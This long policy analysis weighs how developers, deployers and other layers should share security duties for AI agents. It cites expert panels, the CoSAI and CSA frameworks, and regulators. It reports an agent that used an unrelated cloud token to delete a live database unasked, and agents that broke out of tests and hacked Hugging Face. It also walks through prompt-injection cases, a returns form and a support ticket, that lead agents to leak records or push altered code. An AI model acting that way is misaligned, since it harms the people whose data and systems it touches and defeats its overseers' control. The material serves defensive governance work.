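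A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of panellists were within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60% chose the median, though the supplement gives the second threshold as more than 50%. Under either threshold, a median of 4 can count as a consensus even if some panellists chose 3 and others chose 5.

The median ratings followed much the same pattern across most of the 24 risks:

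| Party | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developers | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Infrastructure providers | 2 | Comparatively low |
| Users | 4–5 | 3 at most |
| Affected stakeholders | 4–5 | 2–3 |

The panel also rated governance actors 4–5 for responsibility, so it did not want model developers to carry the duty alone. Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. Consensus was reached on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 for vulnerability, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3.

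The panellists' comments help explain the scores. One gave developers the highest rating because they decide a model's design and default settings. Another compared AI to social media, where individuals share false information but the platforms are the best place to intervene. A third argued that people affected by AI lack both the agency and the leverage to reduce the risks, and that assigning them responsibility would misplace accountability.

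Saeri and colleagues add that a safeguard in one model can reduce many kinds of harm at once. They mainly mean risks where the model itself enables the damage, for instance by helping someone develop a weapon. The argument fits the retailer's leak less well, because that damage also depended on a connection to customer records and an unrestricted e-mail tool, and the model developer supplied neither.

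They also don't expect developers to accept the duty voluntarily, since a company that slows down to invest in safety falls behind its competitors. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that in aviation and pharmaceuticals, the public is also more vulnerable than the companies responsible for safety, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help to close the gap. For AI, such mechanisms are new or absent.

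### The dissenters on security

One of the 24 risks was "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", on which 103 panellists claimed expertise. The category is broader than prompt injection, since it includes flaws in hardware and programming tools. The panel thought infrastructure providers were fairly safe from most risks, but did not rate them as well protected from this one.

Two of the panellists who disagreed with the majority described its position in their comments. One objected to the "consensus view" that model developers are "primarily responsible", a rating of 5 for responsibility. The other questioned why the median expert considered users "highly vulnerable", a rating of 4 for vulnerability. Both were responding, in the second or third round, to the previous round's ratings, which the panel could still have revised. MIT's *Delphi findings*, an interactive chart, gives the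 final ratings.

The first dissenter called it wrong-headed to put the responsibility on model developers. The panellist argued that the vulnerability lies in the whole AI system, not in the model, and that nobody expects a system to secure itself, so whoever deploys the model must manage its security. A model developer that sells access to its model as a service is also a deployer and has duties in that role. The panellist added that it is difficult to hold even ordinary software vendors responsible for vulnerabilities in their products.

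Another panellist, however, thought that only safeguards outside the model could reduce the risk, because a model processes all prompts alike, whoever wrote them, and that these safeguards sometimes fail. If so, the weakness begins in the model, but much of the available protection has to come from outside it. The model developer can supply some of that protection, for instance by filtering what reaches a hosted model, while the application developer and the deployer control the tools and permissions. So the first dissenter seems right that the model developer cannot secure the application alone, but this does not show that the model developer should have only a small part of the duty.

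The panellist who questioned the users' rating thought that the others had misread "vulnerable". In this panellist's view, attackers target the systems of developers and deployers, and users suffer much of the harm without being exposed to the attack. Other panellists evidently counted the harm. Both readings fit part of the study's definition, which covered dependence on AI as well as the damage a party would suffer. A high score for users could therefore mean that panellists thought attackers could reach users directly, or only that users would lose a lot.

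There was similar dissent over privacy. One panellist, writing from experience at a deployer, thought that deployers should be primarily responsible because they choose the suppliers, decide how long to keep data and control who has access to it. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not settle it. The study is good evidence that many specialists want model developers to do more about security. It did not assess how well any particular precaution works, so it does not show whether more work by developers would prevent more attacks than the same work by deployers.

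### Unforeseen uses, small firms and open models

The main objection to an upstream duty is that a maker cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose product. The developer of the retailer's model did not know that somebody would connect it to customer records and let it send e-mail to any address. A Delphi panellist discussing discrimination made a related argument about knives. If the law held manufacturers more responsible than users for knife crime, the panellist argued, manufacturers would eventually sell only blunt knives, and a determined criminal would find another weapon. A model developer that had to answer for every bad outcome might likewise restrict its model for everyone.

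But makers can have a useful duty without predicting each use. A model developer can know that strangers will write some of the text its model reads without knowing about the retailer. It can train the model against known attacks, tell customers which attacks still succeed, choose cautious defaults and respond when researchers report a flaw. The retailer would still have to decide whether the assistant needs e-mail. This answers the objection fairly well, but it supports only the more modest claim that makers should carry more of the duty than they do now, not all of it. Saeri and colleagues similarly want primary responsibility to stay with general-purpose developers and governance actors, while other parties add further layers of defence.

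A heavier duty could also favour large companies. A $1 million security assessment would take 0.01% of annual revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20% at a start-up with sales of $5 million. If the start-up leaves the market, the market becomes more concentrated, and a flaw that one of the remaining developers misses will affect more customers. A regulator could exempt small firms, but a small firm may maintain a tool that thousands of applications use. Basing the duty on how many people depend on a product would make more sense. Even then, the volunteers who maintain free software may have no revenue to pay for the work.

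Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the numerical parameters that make up the model, so anyone can download, run and change it. The developer cannot monitor these copies for attacks or update them, so a duty to do either would probably lead developers to stop publishing their models. That could harm security. Organisations that wanted to run a model on their own computers might turn to less trustworthy suppliers, and ekr warns that a model from an untrusted developer may behave maliciously. For this reason, ekr considers it critical that trusted developers offer both hosted and open-weight models.

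The duty could instead depend on what the developer controls at each stage. Before publication, the developer of an open-weight model can test it against known attacks and publish the results, as the developer of a hosted model can. Afterwards, a company that modifies the model or sells access to it could take over the duty to monitor it and install improvements. This would spare the original developer a task it cannot do, but if someone later discovers a serious flaw, every organisation that runs its own copy will have to replace or protect that copy itself.

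## The case that the organisations deploying AI should carry it

People who want deployers to carry most of the responsibility for security argue first that deployers know more about how the model is used. A model developer can train its model to distrust text in web forms, but the retailer knows that it has connected the model to every customer's address, and the developer does not. Supporters add that the deployer decides how much damage an agent can do and profits from using it. One dissenter on the Delphi panel argued along these lines, and several public authorities came close to the same position in 2026.

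### How context decides whether an action is safe

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of an agent that deletes e-mails. Whether it should delete a message depends on what the message contains, why someone wants it gone and whether the account is for work or private use. Clearing out old messages is routine at most companies but may destroy evidence at a company that faces a lawsuit, and the model developer cannot tell which kind of company is using the agent.

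*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) bases its definition of security on this observation. An agent may read the same text and take the same action in two situations, yet breach security in only one, so the paper defines security as a relation between an action and its context. Under this definition, an action is secure only if it passes four tests. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) phrases the tests as questions, which are easy to apply to the retailer's leak.

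| Test | Question | The retailer's leak |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Is the agent's overall objective sanctioned? | Fails once the assistant adopts the attacker's objective |
| Action alignment | Does the action serve the task the agent is pursuing? | Passes, because sending the records serves that objective |
| Source authorisation | Who gave the command, and did they have the authority? | Fails, because a stranger gave it through a form |
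| Data isolation | Does the information stay where it is allowed to go? | Fails, because the records go to an outside address |

The retailer knows better than anyone which objectives it approves and where its data may go. But the harness must track where each piece of text came from to tell an employee's command from a stranger's, and the application developer writes the harness. The deployer's knowledge is therefore a good reason to have it set the rules, but a weaker reason to make it responsible for enforcing them.

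Software might eventually supply some of the contextual judgement too. Tsai and Bagdasarian propose a system that writes a security policy for each task as it arises, in a form that a person can check. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) measured how consistent such policies are when a model generates them repeatedly. The policies scored 0.91 for consistency of structure but only 0.60 for consistency of meaning. Newer models may do better, but at that level someone who understands the business would still have to read each policy.

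### What a successful attack can reach

A deployer has little influence over how often attackers try, but it decides what they can reach if they succeed. Suppose the retailer holds 50,000 customer records, each leaked record costs $5, and an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding in any year. The expected loss is $5,000 a year. Better training that halves the chance of success would save $2,500 a year. If the retailer instead limits the assistant to the order the customer is returning, a successful attack exposes one record and the expected loss falls to 10 cents a year. The example suits this approach because an assistant that handles returns does not need the other 49,999 records. Better training may be worth more for an agent that needs all the records to analyse sales.

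An agent can also use credentials that a company has left within its reach. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with a password or key. To fix it, the agent took a cloud access token from a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the storage holding the live database. Nobody had asked for the deletion. Brinsa is a commentator, not an investigator, but if the account is right, PocketOS could have prevented the loss by keeping that token where the agent couldn't access it.

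The deployer also chooses the agent because it expects to gain from it. If a retailer kept the savings while its customers bore the losses, it would give the agent wider permissions than the savings justify. But suppliers also profit from the agent, so this is a reason for the deployer to bear a substantial share of the loss, not necessarily all of it.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the most detailed official statement of the deployer's duties. IMDA, the country's infocomm and media regulator, wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Under the framework, these organisations and the people who oversee the agents "remain accountable for the agents' behaviours and actions".

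IMDA first asks the deployer to judge whether a task suits an agent. The risk depends on whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether someone can reverse what it does. The deployer should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs, and agree with suppliers on who handles security. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it can tolerate the risk. Some risk always remains, and the deployer decides whether to accept it. The framework is voluntary, but organisations are still legally accountable for their agents, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

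IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It now lists the use of another company's agent as a separate risk factor and acknowledges that such agents can be hard to observe and control, but the deployer remains accountable. IMDA was writing for deployers, so its focus on what they should do doesn't mean that Singapore wants suppliers to do less.

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, similarly tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an agent's conduct as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or provides the agent. A Canadian tribunal had already held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice. The CMA guidance covers matters such as misleading prices and wrongly refused refunds, but not attacks.

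### The FTC chair's remarks

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made this argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He said he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". When a tool follows an order, he argued, people do not treat the tool as the problem. By his account, AI companies had sometimes called a system uncontrollable, only for its audit trail to show later that it had been following instructions.

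Commentators disagree about whom the FTC chair's position makes liable. *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, a Reuters report published by CNA, took him to mean the developers who instruct agents. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, argues that the logic applies to whoever gave the instruction, which is often the deployer's own staff. In Hennis's example, a sales team gives an agent write access to customer records and asks it to merge duplicates, and the agent merges the records of two different customers. Hennis holds the developer responsible for any fault in the merging logic, and the team responsible for granting access without a review step and giving an untested instruction.

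The disagreement probably arises because Ferguson was speaking after incidents in which AI companies' agents had broken out of the companies' own tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had both trained the model and run the agents, so Ferguson did not need to distinguish developer from deployer. His record suggests he would be reluctant to hold a developer liable for what its customers do. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson opposed an FTC penalty against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, on the grounds that third parties might misuse any general-purpose tool. The FTC withdrew the order under his leadership.

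Ferguson's principle has a more serious gap for prompt injection. In the retailer's leak, the harmful instruction came from the attacker, and attackers are usually out of reach. The employee asked only for the returns to be cleared. To decide who else should answer for the leak, a court or regulator would need a further principle about who should have stopped the attacker's instruction from taking effect, and Ferguson did not offer one. Ferguson was also speaking at a conference, not issuing a rule, although Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR.

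Some security practitioners place responsibility on the deployer more directly. A commentary in SC Media argues that an organisation that gives an agent unrestricted write access to live databases, without approvals or monitoring, has made a business decision, and that its executives should be accountable for the consequences. Like IMDA, the commentary's author wants more from deployers without excusing anyone else. The author would also make vendors liable for foreseeable failures they chose not to fix, and would stop both vendors and deployers from disclaiming all responsibility by contract.

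### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models strengthen the case for holding deployers responsible, because the developer loses control of a model after publishing the weights. The SC Media commentary concludes that accountability then shifts towards whoever deploys and operates the model, and that rules should make this "more explicit".

Norhashim reports in *AI Governance Roundtable #1* that Singaporean officials, companies and academics looked for precedents in other industries. They asked whether a model developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. A component maker makes design choices that shape the finished product and may be the only one who knows its flaws, which is a reason to hold it liable. That reason is weaker if outsiders can examine the model, as they can with an open one. Participants also compared developers, particularly open-source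 ones, to universities, which are not held responsible for what their graduates do.

However, publishing a model's weights gives the deployer more control over the model than knowledge of how it will behave. A company that runs its own copy can retrain the model, screen everything that reaches it and refuse updates. But the weights are billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal which hidden instructions the model will obey. The company has to test for that, as it would with a hosted model. Any weakness from the original training is also present in every copy.

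The business that uses an open-weight model also does not always operate it. A cloud company that hosts the model and rents out access can add filters and replace the model. If a retailer's software supplier built the assistant on an open-weight model, the retailer gains no control over the model and may not know that it is open-weight. The extra duty therefore belongs with whoever runs or modifies the copy, who may not be the deployer. European law does something similar for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to Hennis, a deployer that substantially modifies such a system can take on its provider's duties.

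### What deployers cannot do

Developers and deployers each tend to favour the division of responsibility that suits them. Norhashim reports that developers want to sell their models without significant liability for what deployers do, and want to protect their trade secrets. Deployers want to avoid liability for factors they cannot control, and they need more information about the models from developers, partly because regulators often hold deployers directly responsible. Google's charitable arm funded the roundtable, but the report does not simply side with developers, as it notes that they are often best placed to make changes when a failure affects a whole system.

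Small deployers have the strongest grounds to object to this responsibility. They may have nobody who can assess an agent's security, and they cannot inspect the model or rewrite the harness. Norhashim notes that banks negotiate terms with developers, while other customers may face a "take it or leave it" contract. Heavy responsibility for security would then turn a small deployer into the liability sink that Ryan and colleagues describe, because it would be blamed for a design it could not change.

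IMDA's own advice is hard for such a company to follow. IMDA prefers fixed limits, such as blocking a tool altogether, to written instructions that the model might not follow. A retailer that rents its assistant can block a tool only if the supplier provides a setting for it, and that setting may be too crude. IMDA acknowledges that current authorisation systems usually grant permissions fixed in advance, while agents need permissions that change with the task. This is a problem for the argument from context. If deleting a file is proper in one situation and harmful in another, a deployer with only a simple permission to delete files must allow both or forbid both.

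The framework's examples also come largely from organisations with plenty of expertise, such as Tencent, the bank OCBC and the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees. They show that a capable deployer can control its agents, but they are little evidence of whether a shop with six staff could.

Being unable to inspect the model excuses an organisation less than it may seem to, because employers are responsible for employees whose minds they cannot inspect either. But most employees would find it odd if a returns form included a request for the whole customer list. A trick that fools one employee also may not fool the next, whereas an attack that works on one copy of an assistant will often work on every other company's copy.

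### Less autonomy, fewer permissions or no agent

A deployer that cannot judge an agent can still restrict it, buy a less autonomous one or do without. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells automation software, did the first two when it replaced its own support-ticket system with an agent. It scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

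| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new permissions | Nothing |

Dayos still saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, so restricting an agent need not remove its benefit. However, Dayos's scoring suits mistakes better than attacks. A company can reverse a mistaken password reset, but if an attacker obtained the reset and read confidential files, the company cannot undo the disclosure.

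MSD's way of restricting permissions requires less knowledge of each agent. By default, it confines the agents in a supplier's software to that supplier's own systems, because suppliers may not have tested what happens when their agents act elsewhere. If the retailer adopted this rule, it would lose much of what it bought, because its assistant works by connecting to another company's platform.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand go further. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Taken literally, this would rule out the retailer's assistant. Yet the CMA treats an agent that processes refunds as a normal business tool, and IMDA presents one that runs a payroll as an example of good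 practice, so a retailer seeking advice from public authorities would get conflicting answers.

Declining to deploy is the one precaution that needs no technical skill, and it answers much of the complaint about bargaining power, because a retailer that cannot get safe terms does not have to sign. If enough customers refused, suppliers would also have a commercial reason to improve their products. But a small company can choose sensibly only if it can tell a risky agent from a safe one, and it may never get to choose if its supplier, like ServiceNow, leaves a risky feature on by default.

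## The case for assigning duties layer by layer

A model developer cannot see what a retailer connects to its assistant, and the retailer cannot retrain the model or rewrite the harness. Some security bodies therefore want to divide an AI application into parts and make one party responsible for securing each one, much as cloud computing companies have long divided duties with their customers.

### From cloud computing to AI

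A shared responsibility model lists which security tasks belong to the provider and which to the customer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls its own part security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure that runs its services, and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains that the division depends on the kind of service. A customer that rents basic computing capacity (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS) maintains the operating system itself. If it rents a platform for its own programs (platform as a service, or PaaS), the provider maintains the operating system and the customer secures its code. With finished software (software as a service, or SaaS), the provider runs the whole application, while the customer manages its data and settings and decides who has access.

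Supporters think the scheme can carry over because businesses buy AI in the same three ways they buy cloud services. They can run a model on rented machines, build on a hosted model or subscribe to a finished assistant. Security Boulevard credits the cloud model with making expectations clear and giving both providers and customers a role. But Dave Vellante and Krista Case recall in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) that early customers often thought the cloud company would protect whatever they stored with it, and that Amazon worked to teach them otherwise. Buyers of AI agents may be making the same mistake now, and a published list of duties is a simple way to correct it.

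### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The most detailed version for AI is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose governing board approved it on 26 May. The framework divides an AI system into five layers.

| Layer | What it covers | Who mainly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Regulation, company policy, staff training | Deployer |
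| Information | Data the system may use, access to it, unapproved AI tools | Deployer and model developer |
| Application | The product around the model, its tools and data connections | Application developer and agent-platform supplier |
| Platform | The services that host and run models | Cloud provider and model developer |
| Model provider | Training, testing and known weaknesses of the model | Model developer |

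Earlier schemes had three layers. CoSAI mainly adds the duty to comply with an industry's AI rules, such as those for medical devices, and the duties of the company that trains the model.

CoSAI wants "exactly one accountable party" for each component in every layer. It borrows a distinction from project management, in which the accountable party answers for the result, the responsible party does the work and others support them. For identity and access management, the deployer is accountable, the cloud provider is responsible and the application developer gives support. Naming one accountable party is a sensible answer to the free riding that Varian analysed, because that party cannot assume that somebody else is looking after the component. But CoSAI's rule gives the duty to the component's owner, who may not be the least-cost avoider.

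How much the deployer must do depends on the operating model, meaning the form in which it buys AI. CoSAI's text refers to the usual three models, but its responsibility matrix has four because it separates platforms for building agents from other AI platforms. An appendix also covers a fifth case, in which customers add AI to an ordinary software platform. It describes the four models in the matrix roughly as follows.

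| Operating model | Example | Customer's main duties | Provider's main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI software (AI-SaaS) | Microsoft Copilot | Usage rules, data classification, configuration | Nearly everything technical, including the model |
| AI platform (AI-PaaS) | AWS Bedrock | Designing and securing the application, choosing the model | Hosting, a catalogue of models, basic guardrails |
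| Agent platform (Agent-PaaS) | CrewAI Enterprise | Setting the agent's tasks, limits and tools | Coordination software, connectors, a way to override the agent |
| Rented infrastructure (IaaS) | A downloaded model on rented machines | All AI-specific security | Machines, storage and networks |

The matrix itself is harder to use. It marks the customer's role as "shared" in 11 of 20 cells. It marks the provider's role in every cell as "provider-managed", which its key defines as owning and operating the layer. Yet for rented infrastructure, it also marks the customer's role as "customer-owned", which the key defines as being fully accountable for the layer. A buyer would do better to work from the appendix.

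CoSAI also grades agents by autonomy, from L0, where the system only provides information, to L5, where people review its decisions afterwards. At L0 and L1, the user or deployer is accountable for what the agent does, because a person starts every action. At L2 and L3, where a person approves the agent's plan or supervises its work, the application developer is accountable. At L4 and L5, where agents have the most autonomy, the application developer shares accountability with the agent-platform supplier, which breaks CoSAI's own rule of one accountable party.

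This grading could also weaken a deployer's incentives. If a company stops requiring its staff to start each action, it moves the agent up the scale, and accountability for the agent's behaviour passes to suppliers that may have had no say in the decision. CoSAI limits the problem by keeping the deployer accountable for the boundaries the agent works within.

Vendors must provide evidence that they are carrying out the duties assigned to them. CoSAI's minimum for a model developer includes a model card (a document on the model's intended use, tests and limits), records of the training data and the results of simulated attacks. A cloud provider should supply a summary of its penetration tests, commitments on how it handles incidents and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over a period of months. An agent-platform supplier needs the same kind of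 audit report, plus documents on how its agents behave and how a person can override them. The vendor of a finished assistant should provide whatever evidence applies to the parts it uses.

The organisation running the agent has more to do as the agent becomes more autonomous. It must have the override tested every quarter at L2 and L3, and the kill switch tested every month or after each deployment at L4 and L5. Many vendors would have to disclose much more than they do now, since Staufer and colleagues found that few publish their safety test results.

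### The retailer's leak under the framework

CoSAI works through a case much like the retailer's, in which a prompt injection gets past a customer-facing chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The duties it assigns in that case also fit the malicious returns form.

| Party | What it answers for | What happened in the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's susceptibility to injected instructions, and documenting known weaknesses | The model obeyed a line in a form |
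| Platform supplier | Keeping its customers' systems apart, so that damage cannot spread | This protection held, because the records were the retailer's own |
| Application developer | Guardrails, checks on input, controls on access to data | The harness let a stranger's text set off an export and an e-mail |
| Retailer (deployer) | Classifying its data, deciding what the assistant may reach, planning for incidents | The retailer let the assistant reach every customer's records |

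CoSAI asks users, here the service staff, only to follow the rules for using the system, limit the data they enter and report anything odd, so the employee who asked the assistant to clear the morning's returns did nothing wrong. CoSAI assigns no duties to the people in the records, but it doesn't give them a claim against anyone either.

Three parties' controls failed at once, so assigning one accountable party to each component makes three parties accountable for one leak. CoSAI accepts this and wants investigators to ask which layers' controls failed and who must repair each of them, instead of whose fault the leak was. This organises repairs well, but it does not determine how the three parties should divide the cost.

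CoSAI's scheme leaves a gap around the platform supplier. The supplier could have blocked agents from sending data to unknown addresses, but CoSAI's case holds it responsible only for isolation, which worked. A company that stores customer records also fits none of CoSAI's eight roles neatly, because the platform roles cover hosting models and running agents. If the same company had sold the kit for building the assistant, CoSAI would have given it primary responsibility for safety controls on the assistant's tools.

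Another difficulty is that the returns form is hard to classify. CoSAI assigns an owner to each kind of text that reaches a model. When a business subscribes to a finished assistant, the customer is responsible for "user input" and the application developer is responsible for documents the assistant retrieves. The form could count as user input because the retailer collected it through its own website, or as a retrieved document because the assistant fetched it. The retailer and its supplier could therefore each cite the framework to argue that the other should have checked the text that carried the attack.

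The application developer and the retailer could have a similar argument about access. CoSAI expects the developer to build controls that keep the assistant away from personal data, and the retailer to decide which data the assistant may reach. If the product offers only full access or none, the developer can say that the retailer chose full access, and the retailer can reply that there was no narrower setting.

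### Identity, permissions and behaviour in five sets of guidance

Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)*, published on 22 June 2026, divides responsibilities differently. It extends the alliance's earlier matrix, which distributes 247 security objectives among five kinds of company, to ten layers of an agent system. Its most distinctive idea is the role of Agent Owner, which bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". The model also traces accountability when one agent passes work to another.

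Microsoft publishes a matrix with columns for IaaS, PaaS and SaaS, and places identity and access in a layer called AI usage. Its general cloud guidance says that customers own their data and identities under every type of service. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, describes the same approach for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. Microsoft supplies monitoring and policy tools, while the customer configures them, decides what agents may do and owns the outcomes.

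AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* divides responsibility for a service that runs agents. AWS is responsible for the isolated virtual machine in which each session runs, and the customer is responsible for everything that runs inside it. The customer's duties include access controls, the agent's code and preventing prompt injection. Anthropic describes the four components of an agent but does not assign each one to a party. In Anthropic's products, users choose the agent's tools and can allow, block or require approval for each action.

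| Guidance | Agent's identity | Agent's permissions | Agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Deployer accountable; cloud provider does the work | Deployer sets the rules; application developer builds the limits | User or deployer at L0–L1, application developer at L2–L3, shared with agent-platform supplier at L4–L5 |
| Cloud Security Alliance | No separate owner in its official summary | No separate owner in its official summary | Agent Owner |
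| Microsoft | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| AWS | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Anthropic | No owner named | Users and customers | No single owner; every party contributes |

TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reports that only two of these five assign ownership of the agent's identity, and that they divide it differently. It does not name the two or say who made the comparison, and no earlier version of the claim has surfaced. The documents support a higher count if identity includes access management in general. CoSAI, Microsoft and AWS all make the customer answer for that, although CoSAI has the cloud provider do the work. Counting only explicit statements about an agent's own identity could give two. TecnoAndroid's claim that the five disagree on who answers for behaviour is better supported.

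A separate CoSAI paper, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), deals more directly with agents' own identities. Its announcement, *Who's Minding the Agent*, recommends that every agent have a distinct, verifiable identity with credentials that expire quickly and cover only the current task. An agent should not borrow an employee's login or share an account. Separate identities would help an investigator distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's, whoever owns the agent's identity.

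The table also does not show that vendors can use "customer" to mean companies at different points in the chain. AWS's customer is usually the company that builds the agent. If the retailer's software supplier ran the assistant on AgentCore, the supplier would have the customer duties on AWS's list, and the retailer would not appear on it. When a company subscribes to Microsoft's Copilot, the customer is the deployer. This difference is a good reason to prefer CoSAI's longer list of roles.

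### Guidance from vendors that binds nobody

Companies that sell AI wrote much of this guidance. CoSAI's contributors and reviewers include people from Cisco, Intel, Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell, and CoSAI (2026) also credits ServiceNow and IBM. All the companies named develop or sell technology, and none is a hospital or a bank, though some contributors give no employer.

Vendors' influence is easiest to see in documents that a single company wrote. Microsoft and AWS both make the customer responsible for the agent's permissions and behaviour. AWS also warns that the access policies its command-line tool generates are too broad for live systems. AWS could change what the tool generates, but its division of duties leaves the customer to tighten those policies. ServiceNow's customers were in a similar position with the feature that let one agent call on others.

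CoSAI is tougher on its own members, holding model developers responsible for their models' susceptibility to injection and application developers responsible for supervised agents, so the framework is not simply a way for vendors to pass their duties on to others. However, the model developer's duty may be lighter than it sounds. Nobody can yet remove the susceptibility, so a developer that tests its model and documents the weakness has arguably done what CoSAI asks, while everyone further down the chain still has to deal with attacks.

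CoSAI also acknowledges that the framework sets no penalties for a company that ignores its assigned duties. It leaves liability to regulation and contracts, and contracts may contradict the framework. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" when the provider's AI makes a mistake. A retailer that had signed such terms could not rely on CoSAI's table to shift the loss back to the provider.

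A voluntary framework can still have some legal effect. Courts often look at industry practice when they decide whether a company took reasonable care, and the negligence rule that Varian recommends needs a standard of this kind. But a framework is good evidence of industry practice only if companies follow it, and few seem to have assigned these duties so far. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports on a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK. Nearly all their organisations ran agents that call on other agents, but only 27% had defined who is accountable across such a chain, and fewer than one in ten had a named person formally accountable for what agents do. Gravitee sells software for managing agents and benefits from publicising the gap, so its figures are best treated as rough.

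### Failures that cross several layers

In cloud computing, a customer can often tell whether a failure is its own or the provider's. If data leaks because the customer left a storage folder open to the public, the customer is at fault. In an example from TecnoAndroid, a company copies data from AWS to Salesforce. Each supplier is responsible for its own infrastructure while it holds the data, and the company is responsible for the decision to copy it. Vellante and Case argue that agents are different because authority passes along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers.

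TecnoAndroid describes an attack that passes through several suppliers' systems. A coding agent uses an MCP server to read a support ticket that contains a malicious instruction. The agent follows the instruction and uses a developer's access token to send altered code to GitHub, a site where companies store their software. The harness handles the instruction, the MCP server receives a token, and GitHub records a developer submitting code, so none of the suppliers has a record of the whole attack.

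Each supplier can also give a reason why the check was another party's responsibility. The MCP specification leaves validation to the software that connects to the server and recommends that a person be able to refuse an action, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Atlassian, which makes ticketing software, treats the use of such connections as the customer's choice. GitHub accepts code from anyone with a valid token unless the customer has turned on a protection rule, which by default does not apply to administrators.

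Such chains are common. In the organisations covered by TecnoAndroid's figures, 60% of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop contacted at least two outside suppliers in one month, and 47% contacted at least three. A company can manage an agent fairly well within one supplier's system. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026) that AWS can give an agent its own identity, restrict its access and record its actions. She thinks governing agents that run across several clouds and applications is harder, and that the industry has not fully solved this problem.

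Only identity connects all the steps, because the same credential passes from one supplier to the next. Whoever controls that credential can limit its use, set an expiry date or revoke it everywhere, so the disagreement over identity has practical consequences. Microsoft already gives agents their own identities, but according to TecnoAndroid, when an agent acts on a person's behalf, Microsoft's system attributes risky activity to that person. Access rules written for agents do not cover those requests.

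The Cloud Security Alliance's Agent Owner responds to failures of this kind by making one party answer for the whole chain. However, the owner may get the blame without the means to prevent anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* describes this problem inside companies. In a survey by the internet company Fastly, 73% of organisations said their chief information security officer was ultimately accountable for a breach, although several teams shared the work of handling incidents. When asked whether ownership was clear, 43% said yes and 43% said no. An Agent Owner without authority over budgets, settings and suppliers would be another liability sink. The Agent Owner and CoSAI's component owners work better together, with the Agent Owner coordinating the response and the component owners carrying out the repairs.

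### What a buyer gains from clear ownership

Supporters can argue that clear ownership speeds up the response to an attack, even if no scheme will prevent every one. In the retailer's leak, the first task is to stop the assistant. The software company could suspend it, the platform supplier could revoke its access, or the retailer could disconnect it. If each assumes that another will act, the leak continues. If the assistant sends out 50 records a minute, it leaks 3,000 when somebody stops it after an hour, but 24,000 when the parties take eight hours to agree on who should stop it.

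The need is real, since 58% of Gravitee's respondents had revoked an agent's access during a live incident, but only 6% could do so within an hour. The argument for assigning duties layer by layer is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning than on data. Neither CoSAI nor Gravitee measures whether companies with clear owners respond faster. Financial firms in the survey had the strongest controls, yet they reported the most incidents and the least clarity about ownership, though they may just be better at detecting incidents.

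Clear ownership also gives buyers terms to put in contracts. CoSAI tells organisations to add the responsibility tables to their vendor contracts in the first month of implementation, and to demand specific accountability clauses for the most autonomous agents. The retailer could require its software supplier to test the override every quarter, hand over the results of simulated attacks and name the person who can suspend the assistant. A standard list saves each buyer from writing its own, and a vendor that receives the same request from many customers can prepare the documents once.

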